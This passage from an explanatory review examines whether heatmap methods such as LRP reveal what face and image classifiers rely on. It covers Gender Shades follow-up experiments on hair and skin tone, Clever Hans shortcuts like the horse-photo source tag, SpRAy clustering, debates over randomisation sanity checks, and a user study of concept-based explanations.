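Relevance on the hairline doesn't show what about the hair matters, which could be its length, its colour or its contrast with the forehead. A more direct test is to change one feature of a face and measure how the prediction changes. In response to *Gender Shades*, two studies did this for gender classifiers. Neither used the 2017 networks or Adience, so they can only show whether similar classifiers depend on similar features.

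Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested a classifier sold by IBM, where most of them worked. They collected a close copy of the parliament portraits and digitally lightened or darkened the skin using two methods. Most scores hardly changed. Lightening the skin corrected the classification of only 5 or 9 of 212 darker-skinned women, depending on the method, and darkening it caused new errors for none or 2 of 296 lighter-skinned women. With the more realistic method, lightening very slightly raised the classifier's average female score for darker-skinned women, but the effect was much too small to explain the gap in accuracy.

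Hair seemed a more likely cause. The IBM classifier recognised 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues could not alter hairstyles convincingly, so they trained other classifiers and gave them faces with the hair cropped out. The gap remained, with one classifier getting about 82% of darker-skinned women right, compared with 98% of lighter-skinned women. They concluded that hair was not the cause. Their result shows that such a gap can arise without hair, but it doesn't show how much the IBM classifier relied on hair, because they tested different classifiers on faces without it.

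Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, varied hair length directly. They used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. Each set covered every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders, while other features stayed roughly the same. The researchers compared human annotators' judgements of each face's gender with the answers of two ResNet-50 classifiers. After removing children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, they had 5,335 images.

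Shorter hair led to more errors on women and made almost no difference for men. Skin tone had no consistent effect, which agrees with the IBM experiment. Very few lighter-skinned women in the parliament portraits have short hair, so a classifier that does badly on short-haired women will appear to do badly on dark skin in those portraits.

The result for hair fits the 2017 heatmaps, in which the hairline counted mainly for women and the lower face for men. The support is indirect, since hair length differs from hairline and the classifiers had learned from other photographs. The artificial faces were also not perfectly controlled. At first, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine, which Balakrishnan and colleagues had to correct. They also found that earrings, which they had not measured, may have affected the results.

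The evidence for make-up is weaker. Balakrishnan and colleagues had annotators rate it but did not vary it deliberately. Muthukumar and colleagues used an explanation method that finds the smallest part of a picture needed to produce the same answer. It picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, with the lips looking pink or red, and the nose and forehead for men. They suspect that their network learned to associate make-up with women from its training photographs of celebrities. The lips match the 2017 heatmaps of GoogleNet without pretraining, and the eyes match those of all three networks, but the forehead does not fit with the lower half of the face being the main cue for men. To show that make-up itself changes the answer, someone would have to add or remove lipstick in the same photograph.

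The smile effect needs the same kind of test. The three pictures of one man come close to one, but they may differ in pose or lighting as well as in the smile, and Samek and colleagues discuss only their heatmaps. Editing only the mouth and comparing the network's scores for 60+ before and after would show how much a smile affects the score and whether it ever changes the predicted age group.

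## Can heatmaps help to choose between models?

Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked their networks by accuracy, both on ordinary test photographs and after swapping the test sets, then used a few chosen heatmaps to explain the ranking. They proposed no rule for choosing a model by its heatmaps and computed no score from them. In each comparison, the networks with more convincing heatmaps were also more accurate, so a developer who saw only the accuracy tables would have made the same choice. Heatmaps would be more useful where two models are about equally accurate, or where a high score is misleading.

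### Similar scores, different strategies

The group reported a case of this kind in 2016, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes it again. The group compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches, and the other was a neural network pretrained on other pictures. Both recognised horses very accurately.

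The network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed it mostly in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to Samek and colleagues, nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

To test what the heatmaps suggested, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

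The horse classifier is the best argument for looking at heatmaps before choosing a model. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so a model could score well by relying on the tags. The researchers had to cut and paste parts of the pictures to prove that the classifier did this, but the heatmap showed them where to cut. Adience's five parts also come from a single collection, so a cue such as the shirt collar can raise accuracy in all of them.

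### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A person can look at only so many heatmaps, and may pick the ones that fit a story. The group's answer is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest, for example all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically easier.
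3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, a method that works from the similarity of every pair.
4. Examine the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering derives from those similarities. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated groups, and an analyst then inspects these.

SpRAy produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The other two groups showed the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

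SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, even though they had invented LRP. So the network had a Clever Hans strategy for aeroplanes, although it had looked sound on horses.

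Computing time doesn't limit researchers to a few examples. In a test by Samek and colleagues, LRP produced 204 heatmaps a second for VGG-16. Integrated gradients, which averages the network's sensitivity along a path of altered pictures, produced 5.8 a second, and covering one patch of the picture at a time produced 2.4. At those speeds, heatmaps for all 26,580 Adience photographs would take a little over two minutes with LRP, about 76 minutes with integrated gradients and about three hours with patches.

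SpRAy doesn't show which groups are a problem, and a cue that affects only a few photographs may not form a group at all. It probably works best for cues that stay in one place, like a tag in a corner or padding at an edge. It should suit aligned faces fairly well, since collars and mouths are in roughly the same position in each picture. The review suggests SpRAy as an alternative to screening pictures by hand, but its own findings about age come from individual photographs.

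Samek and colleagues also describe quantifying heatmaps by adding up the relevance of chosen features across chosen examples. With the Adience networks, someone could outline the clothing in each photograph and compare how much relevance each network assigns to it. This would quantify the 2017 observation about clothes and backgrounds, but it would require a propagation rule whose totals are comparable between networks. It is doubtful that the rules used in 2017 meet this requirement.

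### Legible and faithful heatmaps

The review uses the Adience age model to illustrate three recommendations for checking a classifier: try different settings of the explanation method, look for Clever Hans strategies, and check the model again after each attempt to improve it. The last recommendation matters when choosing between models because a new model may have swapped one bad cue for another, as when glasses replaced the smile.

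With the epsilon rule in every layer, the age model's heatmaps were too noisy to read, and a mixture of rules made them legible. But someone who keeps changing the settings until a heatmap makes sense may end up with the one that best matches their expectations. A legible heatmap does not necessarily reflect what the network uses.

Samek and colleagues treat these as separate qualities and measure them differently. They measure legibility by the size of the compressed image file, reasoning that a simpler picture is easier to understand. On VGG-16, heatmaps averaged 698 bytes with patches, 1,828 with LRP and 5,795 with integrated gradients.

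They measure faithfulness by pixel-flipping. A program removes a photograph's pixels one by one, starting with the most relevant, and records the network's score. The faster the score falls, the more faithful the heatmap. All three methods did much better than removing pixels at random. The score fell fastest at first with integrated gradients, but a picture of a dog still looked almost intact to a person after 10% of its pixels were removed. The method had found pixels that strongly affected the network's score, but not the whole dog.

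The review reports pixel-flipping results for networks trained on ImageNet but not for the age model, so it doesn't show whether the legible heatmaps of the bald man were more faithful than the noisy ones.

The noisy heatmaps have a clear mathematical meaning. In a ReLU network without biases, using the basic LRP rule in every layer (the epsilon rule with ε at zero) gives each pixel its value multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. But in deep networks the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical pictures. The review shows this with video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, where the gradient for "barbell" fluctuates much faster than the prediction. Knowing the gradient exactly may therefore be of little help in understanding why the network recognises a barbell.

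Theory also doesn't settle which rule to use. LRP's developers often justify its rules by Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each layer by a linear function around a reference point and uses that function to calculate the contributions. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, showed that the result depends on how the user chooses the reference points. If the points stay constant for small changes in a layer's input, the method is much the same as gradient times input. If they may vary with the input, the theory can justify any heatmap. A rule therefore needs support from experiments.

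### Do the upper layers affect the heatmap?

The most serious objection to LRP is that some of its rules lose information as they pass relevance from the output back to the input. The upper layers of a network turn features into a decision, so a heatmap that hardly depends on those layers can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, relevance depends less and less on its starting point as it passes through more layers. This happens because the rule passes down only positive shares, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix, and the effect of the starting point shrinks as more of these matrices are multiplied together.

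For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The left one passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while the right one passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. Explaining one class starts with all the relevance on the left neuron at the top, and explaining another starts with it all on the right. One layer down, the two classes have splits of 70/30 and 40/60. After two layers the splits are 61/39 and 52/48, and after four they differ by less than one percentage point, so the heatmaps for the two classes would be nearly the same. In one of the paper's examples, VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost identical.

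The proof does not cover the 2017 study's setting of α = 2 and β = −1, which Sixt and colleagues write as α = 2, β = 1. With these values, a neuron with one positive and one negative input passes 200% of its relevance to the positive input and −100% to the negative one. When shares are negative, the difference between two starting points can grow instead of shrinking.

Sixt and colleagues put random relevance values at the top of trained networks, propagated them down, and measured how closely the results from different starting values agreed. They used 200 ImageNet pictures with five random starts each. With α = 2, the results converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of values are proportional. The results from the basic LRP rule did not converge like this.

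Sixt and colleagues also tested the 2017 study's mixture of rules, which uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, and they cite that study as one source for the mixture. On VGG-16, the heatmaps did change when they randomised the upper layers. The fully connected layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the heatmap, but not change which details stood out within an area. The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which averages each feature over the whole picture before a single fully connected layer.

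For the face study, this suggests trusting VGG-16's heatmaps more for broad regions, such as clothing or the lower face, than for fine detail. The review's example of the bald man fits this, since his head counted for two age groups and against a third. GoogleNet's heatmaps call for more caution because, like ResNet-50, it averages over the whole picture before its last layer. Its heatmaps may therefore behave more like ResNet-50's, although Sixt and colleagues did not test it. If they do, the differences between GoogleNet's heatmaps with and without pretraining could reflect the features in its lower layers more than how it used them to classify gender.

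### The reply

Part of the criticism rests on a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The tester replaces a network's weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays much the same can't depend much on what the network has learned. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using this test to rank methods. Lapuschkin and his three co-authors on the face study also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so LRP's developers were defending their own method.

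They start from two tests with conflicting results. LRP did badly in the randomisation test, but it clearly beat several gradient methods when the researchers replaced the most relevant patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell.

They explain this partly by how the randomisation test compares heatmaps. It usually uses the structural similarity index, which includes the covariance of the two images, a measure of how much they vary together. Two heatmaps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get almost the best possible result even though they explain nothing. This gives methods with noisy heatmaps an advantage.

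Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when a model's upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, no upper layer can use it. The contributions of strongly active neurons also tend to dominate, whatever the weights above them. The paper's theorem allows a rough calculation for two equally large groups of neurons with random weights, one group at least ten times as active as the other. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the less active group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3%.

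These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check, since changing a model's weights should have some effect on its explanation. They also admit that blurring patches creates unnatural pictures, so their preferred test also has weaknesses.

The reply is less convincing against the experiment with random relevance values, which did not change the network's weights or use the structural similarity index. Some agreement between heatmaps is expected, because the lower layers were the same each time. But those layers were also the same for the basic LRP rule, which did not converge.

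Two analyses from 2025 explain the low sensitivity to random weights but do not end the dispute. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) studied LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, along with similar methods. They proved that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, the heatmap approximately equals the input picture. A recognisable face in such a heatmap therefore does not prove that the network has learned anything about faces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show the information a network takes from the picture and should not be read as scores for the importance of each pixel. Their proof does not extend to α = 2.

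Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derived limits on the relevance values that the alpha-beta rule can produce. The limits depend on the network's depth but not on the size of its weights. The paper presents this independence from weight size as a strength and as the reason for LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. With the 2017 values of α and β in every layer, the positive relevance could reach 512 times the starting amount after five layers, and about 34 million times after 13. These are worst cases, and real totals are likely to be far smaller. Even so, hot and cold relevance may not be on the same scale in a shallow network as in a deep one, which would undermine a direct comparison of their relevance on clothing.

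### What people can tell from a heatmap

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the relevant pixels are. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an age classifier whose heatmaps highlighted the eyes in three faces. The heatmaps alone did not reveal which features the network had responded to there. These were large irises and round eyes for a child aged 3–7, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for someone aged 25–32, and mainly wrinkles and bags under the eyes for someone over 60.

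Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends LRP, and Lapuschkin was a senior author of the work. CRP follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen part of the network, such as one filter, so it can produce a separate heatmap for each filter. It then finds other pictures in which the same filter received the most relevance, so that a person can guess what the filter detects.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use such explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of predictions for pictures with the border and had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction.

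| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a network's late convolutional layers, came second, ahead of ordinary LRP heatmaps. With every method, participants were better at recognising the border's influence than at ruling it out. A developer relying on heatmaps might therefore reject a sound model because of a cue it doesn't use.

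Participants also misjudged how well they were doing. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although their answers were little better than guesses. They and the participants who saw LRP heatmaps rated their explanations as the clearest. CRP led to the most correct answers but got the lowest rating for clarity.

The task was easier than choosing between real models, because the participants knew which artefact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues say future studies should test how well people discover behaviour that nobody has described to them. A developer comparing two age classifiers would first have to suspect that smiles or glasses might matter.
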